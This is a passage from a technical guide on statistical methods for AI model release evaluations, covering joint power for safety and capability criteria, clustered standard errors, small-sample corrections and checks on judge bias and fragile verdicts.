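Human labels can do more than repeated ratings to correct such errors. Zhang and Martinez gave their statistical model human labels for 10% of the responses. When a judge accepted correct responses more often than incorrect ones, the average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12 percentage points to 3. They selected the labelled responses to match the true proportions of correct and incorrect responses, so a random sample would probably help less. The labels did not make the model better at classifying individual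 responses.

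## Power to pass all the criteria together

The 127 scenarios that give 80% power on capability are too few to give 80% power on both criteria. A failure on either criterion blocks the release, so the developer should plan for the joint power, which is the chance that a good candidate passes both tests in the same evaluation.

### From separate powers to joint power

In terms of the z-scores for the two criteria,

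joint power = P(Z₁ > 1.96 and Z₂ > 1.96).

If the developer repeated the evaluation many times with fresh scenarios, the pair (Z₁, Z₂) would approximately follow a bivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for two quantities that may be correlated. Each z-score has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is the true distance from the null value divided by the standard error. With more than two criteria, the distribution is multivariate normal, and the joint power is the probability that all the z-scores pass their thresholds, which software calculates numerically. If the criteria are independent, the joint power is the product of the separate powers.

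| Scenarios of 10 prompts | Power on safety | Power on capability | Joint power if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| 100 | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| 127 | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| 143 | 95% | 85% | 80% |

A developer could easily choose 88 scenarios by mistake. The safety criterion requires 88 scenarios after the correction for clustering, and the capability criterion requires 872 prompts without the correction, which also rounds up to 88 scenarios of 10 prompts. A developer who forgot the correction for capability would expect 80% power on each criterion and 64% jointly, but the true joint power would be 52%.

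With 143 scenarios, the z-scores have means of 3.57 for safety and 2.98 for capability, and the joint power reaches 80%. This is 16 more scenarios than capability alone needs. Using the t distribution, as in the single-criterion calculation, adds two more scenarios.

### Three kinds of correlation

The table assumes the criteria are independent, but safety and task completion are scored on the same answers, so a single refusal can affect both scores. The same problem arises in cluster-randomised trials that measure two outcomes on each patient. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* (Yang, Moerbeek and colleagues, 2022) shows how it affects joint power.

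In their model, a patient's result on each outcome is the sum of an average, a treatment effect, a deviation shared by everyone in the cluster, and a personal deviation. The shared deviations can be correlated across outcomes, and so can the personal ones. This gives three kinds of correlation, described here in terms of prompts and scenarios, with illustrative values for the constructed example.

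| Symbol | Correlation between | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ0 | The same criterion on two prompts of one scenario | 0.10 for safety, 0.05 for capability |
| ρ1 | Safety on one prompt and capability on another prompt of the same scenario | −0.03 |
| ρ2 | Safety and capability on the same prompt | −0.2 |

Yang and colleagues prove that a higher ICC, ρ0, always reduces the power to pass every test, while a higher ρ1 or ρ2 always increases it. They conclude that assuming small values for ρ1 and ρ2 is cautious. Assuming zero would have been cautious in their simulations, where both were positive. But these correlations can be negative in a release evaluation, and assuming zero then slightly overstates the power to pass every test.

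### Adapting the result to paired differences

The trials in this statistical model assign whole clusters to one treatment or the other, so they compare patients in different clusters. In a release evaluation, both AI models answer every prompt. The developer can still use the same reasoning if each "result" is the difference between the two models' results on a prompt and all three correlations are between these differences.

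The correlation between the two z-scores then follows from counting pairs of prompts. In a scenario of m prompts, the total safety difference and the total capability difference share m same-prompt pairs, each with correlation ρ2, and m(m − 1) different-prompt pairs, each with correlation ρ1. The variance of each total is m times its design effect, in units of the variance of a single difference. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

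correlation of the z-scores = [ρ2 + (m − 1) × ρ1] ÷ √(design effect 1 × design effect 2).

Yang and colleagues derive the same ratio for trials, because the factor for dividing clusters between treatments cancels out. In the example it is

[−0.2 + 9 × (−0.03)] ÷ √(1.9 × 1.45) = −0.28.

A ρ2 of −0.2 doesn't require many refusals. It would arise if the candidate became safer but less complete, or the reverse, on about 2.4% of prompts and never improved or worsened on both criteria together. A candidate that follows instructions better might improve on both criteria on the same prompts, which would make the correlation positive.

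If all scenarios have the same number of prompts, the developer doesn't have to estimate ρ1 and ρ2 separately, because the correlation of the z-scores equals the correlation between the scenario averages on the two criteria. With stored results for two earlier releases, the developer can average the paired differences within each scenario and correlate the averages for the two criteria. The developer needs separate estimates only if the new suite will have a different number of prompts per scenario.

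### When correlation matters

With a correlation of −0.28, 143 scenarios give a joint power of 79.5% instead of 80.1%. The change is small because few evaluations fail on both criteria. The candidate fails the safety test 5.4% of the time and the capability test 15.4% of the time, so

joint power = 100% − 5.4% − 15.4% + chance of failing both.

Correlation affects only the last term. That term is 0.8% if the criteria are independent, and it can range from zero to 5.4%, the smaller of the two failure rates. The joint power is therefore between 79.2% and 84.6% whatever the correlation. Three more scenarios, for a total of 146, would guarantee at least 80% joint power under the normal approximation.

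The same calculation shows that correlation between criteria matters more when each criterion fails often or when there are many criteria. Joint power is then much higher if failures coincide in the same evaluations than if they are spread over different ones.

| Criteria and their separate powers | Guaranteed minimum | Independent | All correlated at 0.5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at 94.6% and 84.6% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 85% |
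| Two, at 80% each | 60% | 64% | 69% | 80% |
| Five, at 95.6% each | 78% | 80% | 85% | 96% |
| Five, at 80% each | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |

Two independent criteria with equal power must each have 89.4% power to reach a joint power of 80%, which takes about 31% more prompts than a single criterion at 80%. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* points out that a substantial increase in sample size might be impossible in trials for rare diseases. An AI developer could have similar trouble if each scenario takes a specialist weeks of work.

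With five independent criteria, each needs 95.6% power for an 80% chance that all pass, because 0.956⁵ is 0.80. If all five were as demanding as the capability criterion, the developer would need 217 scenarios instead of 127. Raising the power for each criterion to 96% takes only five more scenarios, 222 in total, and guarantees at least an 80% chance that all pass whatever the correlations, because the chance of failing at least one criterion is then at most five times 4%, or 20%. Estimating the ten correlations between criteria is therefore hardly worth the effort.

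Some medical outcomes are correlated strongly enough to reduce the number of clusters a trial needs. Yang and colleagues applied their method to data from the Kerala Diabetes Prevention Program, an Indian trial that assigned 60 polling areas to either a peer-support programme or an education booklet. They planned a hypothetical trial that had to show an effect on both systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The two measures had a within-patient correlation of 0.79, and the ICCs were 0.05 and 0.12. To detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power, the trial would need 50 areas averaging 17 patients each. The variances they report imply a correlation of about 0.85 between the two test statistics. If the outcomes were independent, the trial would need about 54 areas.

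The ICCs still mattered more than ρ1 and ρ2. With all 60 areas, predicted power ranged from 67% to 99% as the researchers varied the correlations, and it fell as the ICC for systolic pressure rose. In the constructed example, the ICCs also matter more. If both were twice as high as planned, 143 scenarios would give a joint power of only 62%. An optimistic guess about the candidate lowers joint power further, to 48% if the true capability loss is 1 point. A developer with limited time should therefore check these assumptions before refining ρ1 and ρ2.

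### How well the formula predicted simulated trials

Yang and colleagues tested their formula by simulation. For each combination of effects, correlations and cluster sizes, they calculated the number of clusters needed for at least 80% power, generated 1,000 artificial trials of that size and counted how many passed every test. The clusters averaged 60 or 80 patients, and no design had more than 30 clusters.

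With two outcomes, the simulated power was usually higher than predicted, ranging from 1.6 points below the prediction to 4.8 points above it. Increasing ρ2 from 0.2 to 0.5 generally changed the predicted power by less than 1 point.

They also measured false positives by setting one effect to zero and leaving the other large. At a nominal level of 5%, the simulated rates ranged from 3.5% to 7.9%. The researchers describe these rates as generally close to the nominal level, but the highest, from a design with only 22 clusters, is about four standard errors above 5%, more than chance would easily explain even across dozens of designs. A developer with so few scenarios should simulate the false-pass rate as well as the power.

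Having few clusters also makes the test stricter. Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances by using a t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus twice the number of outcomes. Eight clusters and three outcomes leave 2 degrees of freedom, which raises the one-sided 5% critical value from 1.64 to 2.92. Testing each criterion separately in a release evaluation avoids this increase, because the degrees of freedom then don't depend on the number of criteria.

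### Unequal scenarios

When clusters are the same size, analysing the outcomes jointly gives the same effect estimates and standard errors as analysing them separately. A developer whose scenarios are all the same size therefore gains no precision from a more complicated joint model. When sizes differ, the joint model uses information from one outcome to improve the estimate for another, and Yang and colleagues found that this slightly reduces the loss of precision.

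In their simulations, unequal cluster sizes raised the required number of clusters surprisingly little. One design with an average of 60 patients per cluster needed 22 clusters of equal size. When the CV of the cluster sizes rose to 0.8, with sizes from about 2 to 200, it needed 24. The same design with a ρ2 of 0.5 instead of 0.2 needed 26, although a higher ρ2 should increase power when clusters are equal. The likely reason is that the joint model protects less against unequal sizes when ρ2 is high.

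As with the 11% rule for a single criterion, these increases are small only if a statistical model sets the weights. With an ICC of 0.05, an average cluster size of 60 and a CV of 0.8, unequal cluster sizes raise the variance by about 13% with those weights and by about 49% if every prompt has equal weight.

When every prompt has equal weight, the earlier adjustment for unequal scenario sizes also works in the correlation formula, with (1 + CV²) times the average size replacing m. For the earlier mix of scenarios with 5 and 30 prompts, the correlation of the z-scores changes from −0.28 to −0.32, which hardly matters. But the design effects rise to 2.9 and 1.95, and the developer needs about 200 scenarios instead of 143.

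### Separate prompts and the weakest criterion

In the constructed example, every prompt measures both criteria. Many developers instead use one suite for safety and another for capability. If the suites share no scenarios, their sampling errors are independent and the joint power is the product of the two powers. With 10 prompts per scenario, the smallest pair of suites has about 124 scenarios for safety and 156 for capability. Together they have 280 scenarios and 2,800 prompts, nearly twice the shared suite's 143 scenarios and 1,430 prompts.

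Dividing those 280 scenarios badly greatly reduces the joint power. With 180 for safety and 100 for capability, the powers are 98% and 70%, and the joint power is only 69%. Adding more safety scenarios could not raise it above 70%. The developer should add each scenario to the criterion whose power would increase by the largest proportion relative to the scenario's cost, which is usually the criterion with the lower power.

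A third arrangement uses the same scenarios for both criteria but different prompts. A shared-mailbox scenario might have ten prompts that tempt the agent to delete something and ten ordinary tidying tasks. There are no same-prompt pairs, so ρ2 disappears from the formula. With m₁ safety prompts and m₂ capability prompts in each scenario,

correlation of the z-scores = ρ1 × √(m₁ × m₂) ÷ √(design effect 1 × design effect 2).

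With ten prompts of each kind per scenario and a ρ1 of −0.03, this is −0.18. The 143 scenarios still give about 80% joint power, but the evaluation now runs 2,860 prompts. The developer can raise the joint power to about 81.5% without running more prompts by using 8 safety prompts and 12 capability prompts per scenario.

Trials have the same structure when a treatment must help two groups of patients in the same clusters. *Sample Size Requirements to Test Subgroup-Specific Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials* reports simulated power close to the predicted power in almost all the cases it covers. Multiplying the sample size of an individually randomised trial by the simple design effect always gave too many clusters, and the dedicated formula required 17% to 59% fewer. This may be partly because the simple design effect uses the size of the whole cluster, while each group has only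 some of its patients. With ten safety and ten capability prompts per scenario, the safety design effect is 1.9. Using all 20 prompts would give 2.9 and make the safety suite about 50% too large.

If every prompt measures both criteria, the developer also has to choose how many prompts to put in each scenario. This table gives the number of scenarios needed for 80% joint power, assuming independence and the earlier costs of $100 per scenario and $10 per prompt.

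| Prompts per scenario | Scenarios | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 229 | 1,145 | $34,350 |
| 10 | 143 | 1,430 | $28,600 |
| 12 | 129 | 1,548 | $28,380 |
| 20 | 101 | 2,020 | $30,300 |
| 50 | 76 | 3,800 | $45,600 |

The best size for the two criteria together is about 12 prompts, between the best sizes for safety and capability alone.

### Binary criteria

Yang and colleagues assume continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, but graders often score an answer as safe or unsafe. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with multiple binary co-primary endpoints* (Li, Cao and Zhang, 2020) gives a method for two or more yes-or-no outcomes. The method uses the same three kinds of correlation and a formula for the joint distribution of the test statistics.

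Their method relies on generalised estimating equations, which estimate average effects from clustered data without fully modelling how the results in a cluster arise. Li and colleagues use the "working independence" version, which estimates the effects as if all patients were independent and then corrects the standard errors for clustering. A developer would analyse a release evaluation in a similar way, by averaging the paired differences with fixed weights and calculating a clustered standard error. Yang and colleagues object that working independence can waste information and so require a larger sample. This objection matters less if the developer has chosen the weights to represent a particular population of tasks.

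Neither method exactly describes paired differences of binary scores, which can be +1, 0 or −1. This is usually a minor problem for planning because the tests use averages over many scenarios, which are approximately normal even though the individual differences are not. The approximation becomes unreliable when there are few scenarios or when unsafe answers are very rare.

### Calculating joint power with crt2power

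*crt2power* (Owen, 2025) is free software for planning cluster-randomised trials with two continuous co-primary outcomes. It runs in the statistical language R, and Owen and colleagues also offer a web version that requires no programming. It can calculate the power to pass both tests, or the number of clusters or cluster size needed for a target power.

The software is designed for trials with separate groups of clusters, so it doubles the variance and a developer has to adapt the inputs. Entering half the variance of the paired difference cancels this doubling, and the number of clusters per group then stands for the number of scenarios. For the constructed example, the inputs are:

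| Input | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| dist | "MVN" | Use the multivariate normal distribution |
| K | 143 | Scenarios |
| m | 10 | Prompts per scenario |
| alpha | 0.025 | One-sided level for each test |
| beta1, beta2 | 0.05, 0 | True differences on safety and capability |
| varY1, varY2 | 0.07375, 0.05 | Half the variances of the paired differences |
| rho01, rho02 | 0.10, 0.05 | ICCs of the paired differences |
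| rho1, rho2 | −0.03, −0.2 | Correlations between the criteria |
| deltas | 0, −0.03 | Null values on safety and capability |

These inputs should give a power of about 0.795. The level and the sign of "deltas" are easy to get wrong. The default level is 0.05, twice the level in the example. The manual describes "deltas" as non-inferiority margins, but the code in *R/calc_pwr_conj_test.R* subtracts them from the true differences, so a permitted loss of 3 points has to be entered as -0.03. Entering +0.03 would require the candidate to gain more than 3 points of capability, and the calculated power would be almost zero.

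The third is the distribution, which by default is a t distribution with degrees of freedom based on two groups of clusters. For 10 scenarios the function would use 16 degrees of freedom, but a paired analysis has only 9. The normal option avoids this error but overstates power when there are few scenarios. In an example by Owen and colleagues with six clusters in each group, the one-sided test has 85% power under the normal distribution and 78% under the t distribution.

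The function's adjustment for unequal clusters assumes that the weights come from a statistical model, so it is too optimistic when the weights are fixed. The software also handles only two outcomes. *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials with Multiple Primary Endpoints* (Kolampally and Kohl, 2017) describes another R package, mpe, for trials in which several outcomes must all succeed. A developer could also supply the z-score means and correlations from the formulas above to any program that calculates multivariate normal probabilities.

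### Planning by simulation

Simulation is safer when scenarios are few or differ greatly in size, or when the release rule has unusual features. The developer generates artificial evaluations with known true effects and counts how many pass.

1. Write the complete analysis as a program, including the weights, the clustered standard errors, the critical values and the final verdict. The simulation should use the same program as the real evaluation.

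2. Set the scenario sizes. If the suite doesn't exist yet, draw sizes from earlier suites. Yang and colleagues drew theirs from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers, and rounded them to whole numbers. A developer who does the same should set any zeros to 1.

3. Choose the true rates for each model. For example, the current model might be safe on 85% of prompts and the candidate on 90%, while both complete 80% of tasks. Also choose how often the models disagree, such as the 10% and 5% of prompts in the safety example.

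4. Generate four scores for every prompt, one for safety and one for task completion from each model. To do this, draw four correlated normal numbers for each scenario and another four for each prompt, and add them together. Each score is 1 if its total exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets to produce the chosen rate.

5. Generate one very large data set, with perhaps 100,000 scenarios, and calculate the disagreement rates, the ICCs of the paired differences and the correlations between criteria. Converting normal numbers to zeros and ones usually weakens correlations, so the first attempt will probably miss the targets. Adjust the correlations in step 4 until the data match.

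6. Generate 10,000 evaluations of the planned size and run the analysis on each. Record the share that pass safety, capability and both. At a joint power of 80%, the simulation error is about 0.4 points with 10,000 evaluations and 1.3 points with 1,000.

7. Change the number of scenarios until the share passing both reaches the target.

8. Check the false-pass rate by setting the true safety gain to zero and capability far above its limit. Then set the true capability loss to exactly 3 points and the safety gain far above zero. Neither candidate should pass more than about 2.5% of the time. If one does, the analysis needs a correction before the developer relies on its power.

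9. Repeat the power calculation with higher ICCs and smaller true effects. Choose a size that gives acceptable power under the worst assumptions the developer considers realistic.

A developer with many past results can replace steps 3 to 5 by drawing whole scenarios at random, with replacement, from an earlier comparison of two models. Each drawn scenario keeps all its scores on both criteria, so the simulated data preserve the real correlations and the developer need not estimate them. However, the simulated candidate has the same average effects as the earlier one. To plan for a different effect, the developer can change some of the stored scores at random, but this also changes the variances and correlations, so the check in step 5 is still necessary.

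## Analysing the results and reaching a verdict

Suppose the developer runs the planned evaluation, with 143 scenarios of 10 prompts each. On safety, the candidate does better than the current model on 140 of the 1,430 prompts and worse on 74, a measured gain of 4.6 percentage points. On task completion, it does better on 63 and worse on 80, a measured loss of 1.2 points. These estimates suggest that the candidate is safer and that its task-completion loss is within the 3-point margin, but the verdict also depends on their standard errors.

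### From paired differences to lower bounds

The developer carries out the first four steps separately for each criterion.

1. Subtract the current model's score from the candidate's on every prompt.
2. Subtract the average difference from each of these differences, then add up the results within each scenario.
3. Square the scenario totals, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts. This is the clustered standard error.
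4. Subtract about two standard errors from the average difference to get the lower bound.
5. Pass the candidate if the lower bound for every criterion is above its limit.

Miller combines steps 2 and 3 in one formula. For n prompts,

clustered standard error = (1 ÷ n) × √[Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄) × (d_jc − d̄)],

where d_ic is the paired difference on prompt i of scenario c and d̄ is the average difference. For each scenario, the sums over i and j cover every pair of its prompts, including each prompt paired with itself, so together they equal the square of the scenario's total.

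The formula accounts for clustering by squaring each scenario's total. Suppose the overall average difference is 0.05, and the candidate improves on four prompts in a group of four scenarios with ten prompts each. If each scenario contains one improvement, each total is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the squares add up to 1. If one scenario contains all four improvements, its total is 3.5 and the others are −0.5, so the squares add up to 13.

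Miller reports that clustered standard errors are 3.05 times the naive ones on the reading test DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The MGSM ratio is equivalent to an ICC of about 0.28 for a single model's scores.

Miller's formula slightly underestimates the standard error when there are few clusters. For k scenarios of equal size, multiplying by √(k ÷ (k − 1)) corrects this, and the multiplier in step 4 should come from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten scenarios, using the uncorrected formula and a multiplier of 1.96 would raise the false-pass rate from 2.5% to about 4.8%, even if the scenario averages were normally distributed. With 143 scenarios, the rate would be 2.6%, so the corrections make little difference.

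In the constructed example, the results are:

| | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difference | +4.6 points | −1.2 points |
| Limit for the lower bound | 0 | −3 points |
| Standard error ignoring scenarios | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Clustered standard error | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Lower bound ignoring scenarios | +2.6 | −2.8 |
| Lower bound with the clustered error | +1.8 | −3.2 |
| Upper bound with the clustered error | +7.4 | +0.8 |

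The candidate passes on safety with either standard error. On capability, it passes only if the analyst ignores the clustering by scenario. The correct lower bound of −3.2 does not rule out a loss larger than the margin, so the candidate does not pass the evaluation.

### Passed, shown to fail or unresolved

The capability result doesn't show that the candidate is unacceptable either. Its upper bound is +0.8, so the data are also consistent with a small improvement. A developer can separate three verdicts:

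| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Passed | Every lower bound is above its limit |
| Shown to fail | At least one upper bound is below its limit |
| Unresolved | Neither of these is true |

The verdict here is unresolved. If the measured loss had been 5.2 points with the same standard error, the upper bound would have been −3.2 and the evaluation would have shown that the candidate fails.

Both "unresolved" and "shown to fail" block the release, but a candidate shown to fail needs more training, while an unresolved one may only need a larger evaluation. If the true loss is 1.2 points, a fresh evaluation with about 350 scenarios would have 80% power on capability. The developer shouldn't keep adding scenarios and retesting until the candidate passes, because each new test gives a bad candidate another chance to pass.

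With 143 scenarios, the good candidate from the planning stage has an 80% chance of passing and an almost 20% chance of an unresolved verdict. A candidate with a true capability loss of 6 points would be shown to fail about 85% of the time.

The "shown to fail" verdict follows an "any" rule, because one upper bound below its limit is enough. The developer should therefore use the 1.25% level for each of the two upper bounds to limit false failures to 2.5%, and keep the lower bounds at the 2.5% level.

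### When scenarios are few or unequal

With 143 scenarios of equal size, all the standard methods give nearly the same bounds. The choice of method matters more if there are only a dozen scenarios or if one scenario supplies a large share of the prompts.

The t-based bound is exact for any number of scenarios if their averages are independent, normally distributed and equally precise. Unequal scenario sizes break the last condition. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, argue that no number of clusters is always safe. They consider the method fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases but possibly unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. In simulations they cite with 201 clusters, one of which contained half the data, tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis almost 50% of the time.

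Adding many tiny scenarios does not help much when every prompt has equal weight. In an example from MacKinnon and colleagues, a sample with 25 clusters of about 200 observations each and 15 clusters of only a handful behaves like one with 25 clusters rather than 40. Trials can also give unreliable results when very few clusters receive the treatment, but a release evaluation avoids this problem because both models answer the prompts in every scenario.

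#### CR2 and the jackknife

A large scenario pulls the overall average towards its own average, which makes its total in step 2 too small. The CR2 correction enlarges the totals to compensate. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky, 2016) describes it as making the variance estimate unbiased under a working model, which is an assumed pattern of variances and correlations. For a simple average, if the working model assumes the differences are independent with equal variance, CR2 divides each squared total by 1 minus the scenario's share of the prompts, so the squared total of a scenario with half the prompts doubles.

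Analysts usually combine CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, which are lower when a few clusters largely determine the standard error. With 19 scenarios of 10 prompts and one of 190, the same working model gives about 3.6 degrees of freedom instead of 19, so the multiplier rises from 2.09 to about 2.9. If prompts in the large scenario are correlated, this multiplier is still too small.

The cluster jackknife leaves out one scenario at a time and calculates the standard error from how much the average changes. It corrects more strongly than CR2 when scenarios differ in size, and gives the same standard error as the ordinary corrected formula when they are all the same size.

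Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, simulated tests with 2,000 observations in 50 clusters. In the design with unequal clusters, sizes ranged from about 3 to more than 150 observations. A valid test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. The table gives the range of rejection rates across the within-cluster correlations they simulated.

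| Method | Equal clusters | Unequal clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustered error, t with 49 degrees of freedom | 4.7–7.3% | 5.6–10.9% |
| CR2 error, t with 49 degrees of freedom | 4.5–6.7% | 4.9–8.9% |
| Jackknife error, t with 49 degrees of freedom | 4.4–6.0% | 4.4–6.9% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 4.8–5.5% | 4.7–5.4% |

These tests were of a regression slope, so the error rates may differ for an average paired difference. Satterthwaite degrees of freedom would probably have lowered the CR2 test's error rate, but the test did not use them. MacKinnon and colleagues knew of no evidence that such adjustments to the degrees of freedom outperform the jackknife or the wild cluster bootstrap across a range of settings.

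#### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one that the analyst generates from the data. To test capability, the analyst adds 3 points to every paired difference, which makes the null hypothesis an average difference of zero. In each of perhaps 9,999 rounds, the computer reverses the signs of all the differences in each scenario with probability one half, then recalculates the t statistic. The candidate passes the capability test if no more than 2.5% of these statistics are at least as high as the one calculated before any signs were reversed.

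Reversing the signs of whole scenarios preserves their sizes and the correlations within them. The method assumes that scenario totals are roughly symmetric around the null value, which is doubtful when a few scenarios contain rare but severe failures. The number of scenarios also limits how small the p-value can be. Five scenarios allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 3.1%, and no candidate could pass at the 2.5% level. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest multiplying by random values from a six-point distribution instead, which allows many more patterns. They recommend some version of the wild cluster bootstrap for almost every analysis but warn that the standard version becomes less accurate with fewer or more varied clusters.

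#### Resampling, estimating equations and mixed models

A simpler bootstrap draws whole scenarios at random with replacement and recalculates the average. It assumes that the scenarios in the suite represent the wider population well, which is unlikely when there are few. Its 95% intervals contained the correct score 85% of the time with Qiu's ten templates, 53% of the time with two software repositories, and never with one. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

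Generalised estimating equations can treat prompts as either independent or correlated. Treating them as independent gives the same result as the ordinary clustered formula, apart from small corrections, and has the same weakness when there are few clusters.

A mixed model describes each paired difference as an overall average plus a random deviation for the scenario and another for the prompt. It can also include a second grouping, such as pressure messages that appear in every scenario. However, it usually assumes normal distributions and needs enough clusters to estimate the variation between them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) suggests at least about 20 clusters.

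When scenarios differ in size, fitting a mixed model determines how much weight each scenario gets. In the earlier example with 80 scenarios of 5 prompts and 20 of 30, task completion changed by −2.8 points with equal weight per prompt and +0.4 with equal weight per scenario. A mixed model with an ICC of 0.05 would give about −1.4, which does not match either average. Estimating equations that treat prompts within a scenario as correlated have the same problem.

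Lin recommends CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom or the wild cluster bootstrap as checks when there are fewer than about 20 clusters, and advises treating results as descriptive when there are fewer than about five. For a release decision, the t-based bound is a good default when there are many scenarios of similar size. When scenarios are few or unequal in size, the developer could require the candidate to pass with both the jackknife error and the wild cluster bootstrap, a choice it should make before seeing the scores. None of these methods is reliable for criteria where only a handful of unsafe actions occur, and those criteria need exact intervals.

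### Keeping the criteria together

Applying the joint rule doesn't require knowing the correlation between safety and capability, but the correlation matters for quantities that combine the criteria, such as a weighted score or the probability that both true values are acceptable.

When resampling to estimate a quantity that depends on both safety and capability, the analyst draws scenarios and takes all the safety and capability results from each one. Drawing scenarios separately for each criterion would remove the correlation between the criteria. In the constructed example, the average safety difference and the average capability difference have a correlation of −0.28. The mean of the two has a standard error of 0.74 points, but separate draws would give 0.86. With a positive correlation, separate draws would make the standard error too small.

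If the safety and capability suites use different prompts in the same scenarios, the analyst should still draw whole scenarios. Separate draws are correct only if the two suites share no scenarios.

### What evalci can calculate

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library for comparing language models from a table with one score per item. The library provides confidence intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons and power calculations. Its function `cluster_ci` calculates an interval by resampling whole clusters.

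Its paired comparison treats items as independent, and the paper doesn't describe a test against a margin, a rule for several criteria, CR2 or the wild cluster bootstrap. If each of the 1,430 prompts in the constructed example were treated as an item, this comparison would give a capability interval of about −2.8 to +0.4. A developer who compared that interval with the margin would wrongly pass the candidate. The library's Holm correction also doesn't suit the joint rule, because it protects against false claims when any one success is enough.

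A developer can avoid the clustering problem by entering each model's average for each scenario as an item. Adding 0.03 to the candidate's capability averages turns the comparison with zero into a test against the 3-point margin. The library's permutation test then flips signs by whole scenario, much as the wild cluster bootstrap does. Its p-value appears to be two-sided, so a pass requires both a positive shifted difference and a p-value below 0.05. In the constructed example, the p-value would be about 0.08. Using scenario averages gives every scenario equal weight.

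Chandrahas checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated data sets. This is enough to catch a serious programming error, but a true coverage of 92% could easily look like 95%. A developer with few scenarios should run its own simulation of the false-pass rate.

### Checking whether the verdict is fragile

A single scenario can change the verdict. Suppose that in one scenario of ten tasks, the candidate fails five more than the current model. Leaving out that scenario reduces the measured capability loss from 1.2 points to 0.8 and the standard error from 1.01 to 0.95. The lower bound rises from −3.2 to −2.7, and the candidate would pass.

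The developer should not drop the scenario for that reason. It should check whether the test worked, for example whether the simulated mailbox loaded for both models. If the test worked, the failures are evidence about the candidate, and users may have trouble with similar tasks. The same check can reveal a pass that depends on one unusually favourable scenario.

*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) proposes measures to find clusters that could have a large effect on the result. For a simple average with equal weight per prompt, a scenario's leverage is its share of the prompts. In a suite of 143 scenarios, the average share is about 0.7%, so a scenario with a far larger share deserves attention.

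The developer can also recalculate the standard errors under other plausible cluster definitions. Suppose the 143 scenarios come from 70 templates, and clustering by template raises the standard error for safety from 1.40 to 1.70 points. The lower bound falls to +1.2, so the candidate still passes on safety. It would fail only if the standard error reached about 2.3 points. On capability, a finer grouping might reduce the standard error enough for the candidate to pass, but the developer should base the verdict on the grouping in the plan.

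Missing outputs need a similar check. The plan counts timeouts and crashes as failures to complete the task, but some records may disappear for unrelated reasons, such as a corrupted log. Suppose safety results are missing for 14 prompts and the main analysis counts each as no difference. In the worst case, where the candidate did worse on all 14, the measured gain would fall from 4.6 to 3.6 points and the lower bound to about +0.8, so the missing results cannot change the safety verdict.

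### Judge error shared across prompts

Clustered standard errors account for variation between scenarios, but not for a mistake that affects every scenario in the same way, because such a mistake changes the average difference without making the results more variable.

Suppose a language model judges whether each answer was safe. The candidate has learned to explain its actions politely, and the judge often mistakes this for safe conduct. Both models are truly safe on 85% of prompts. The judge labels 10% of the current model's unsafe answers as safe, but 35% of the candidate's, and it makes no mistakes on safe answers. The measured safety rates are then

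current model: 85% + 0.10 × 15% = 86.5%;

candidate: 85% + 0.35 × 15% = 90.25%.

The candidate appears 3.75 points safer, although there is no true gain. With a clustered standard error of 1.40, it would pass the safety test about 76% of the time instead of 2.5%. Doubling the number of scenarios would raise the pass rate to about 97%.

If a judge mistakes politeness for safety and one model is more polite, the judge's error rates will differ between the two models. This can create a difference in measured safety where none exists, and repeated ratings would not remove it. A second language model is a cheap way to check the judge, but it may make the same mistake.

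A better check is to have people label both models' answers in a random sample of scenarios without knowing which model wrote each answer. Suppose they find that the judge overstated the safety gain by 1.5 points, with a clustered standard error of 0.8. The corrected gain is 4.6 − 1.5 = 3.1 points. If the errors in these two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of the corrected gain is √(1.40² + 0.8²) = 1.61. The lower bound falls from +1.8 to about −0.1, so the candidate no longer passes on safety. Human labels also contain errors, but these errors are less likely to favour one model if the labellers cannot tell the models apart.

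### The probability that both criteria hold

A developer might prefer to estimate directly the probability that the candidate meets both criteria. A Bayesian analysis can do this by combining the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believed about the true differences before the evaluation.

With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the true differences have approximately a bivariate normal distribution. Its means are the measured differences, its standard deviations are the clustered standard errors, and its correlation is −0.28. In the constructed example,

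P(safety gain > 0) = 99.9%;

P(capability change > −3 points) = 96.3%;

P(both) = 96.3%.

Before rounding, the joint probability is slightly below the capability figure. An analyst can also approximate the joint probability by resampling whole scenarios and counting how often both average differences exceed their limits.

This figure is easy to explain, and it distinguishes a candidate that narrowly fails from one that fails by a wide margin. But the release decision depends on the threshold set for the figure. A rule that requires a joint probability of 95% would pass this candidate, although the intersection-union test would not. The 95% rule would also pass a candidate exactly at the capability limit and far above the safety limit about 5% of the time.

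Raising the threshold to 97.5% makes the Bayesian rule stricter than the test. Suppose two criteria each have a 98% probability of being met, independently of each other. Both lower bounds are above their limits, so the candidate passes the test, but it fails the Bayesian rule because the joint probability is only about 96%.

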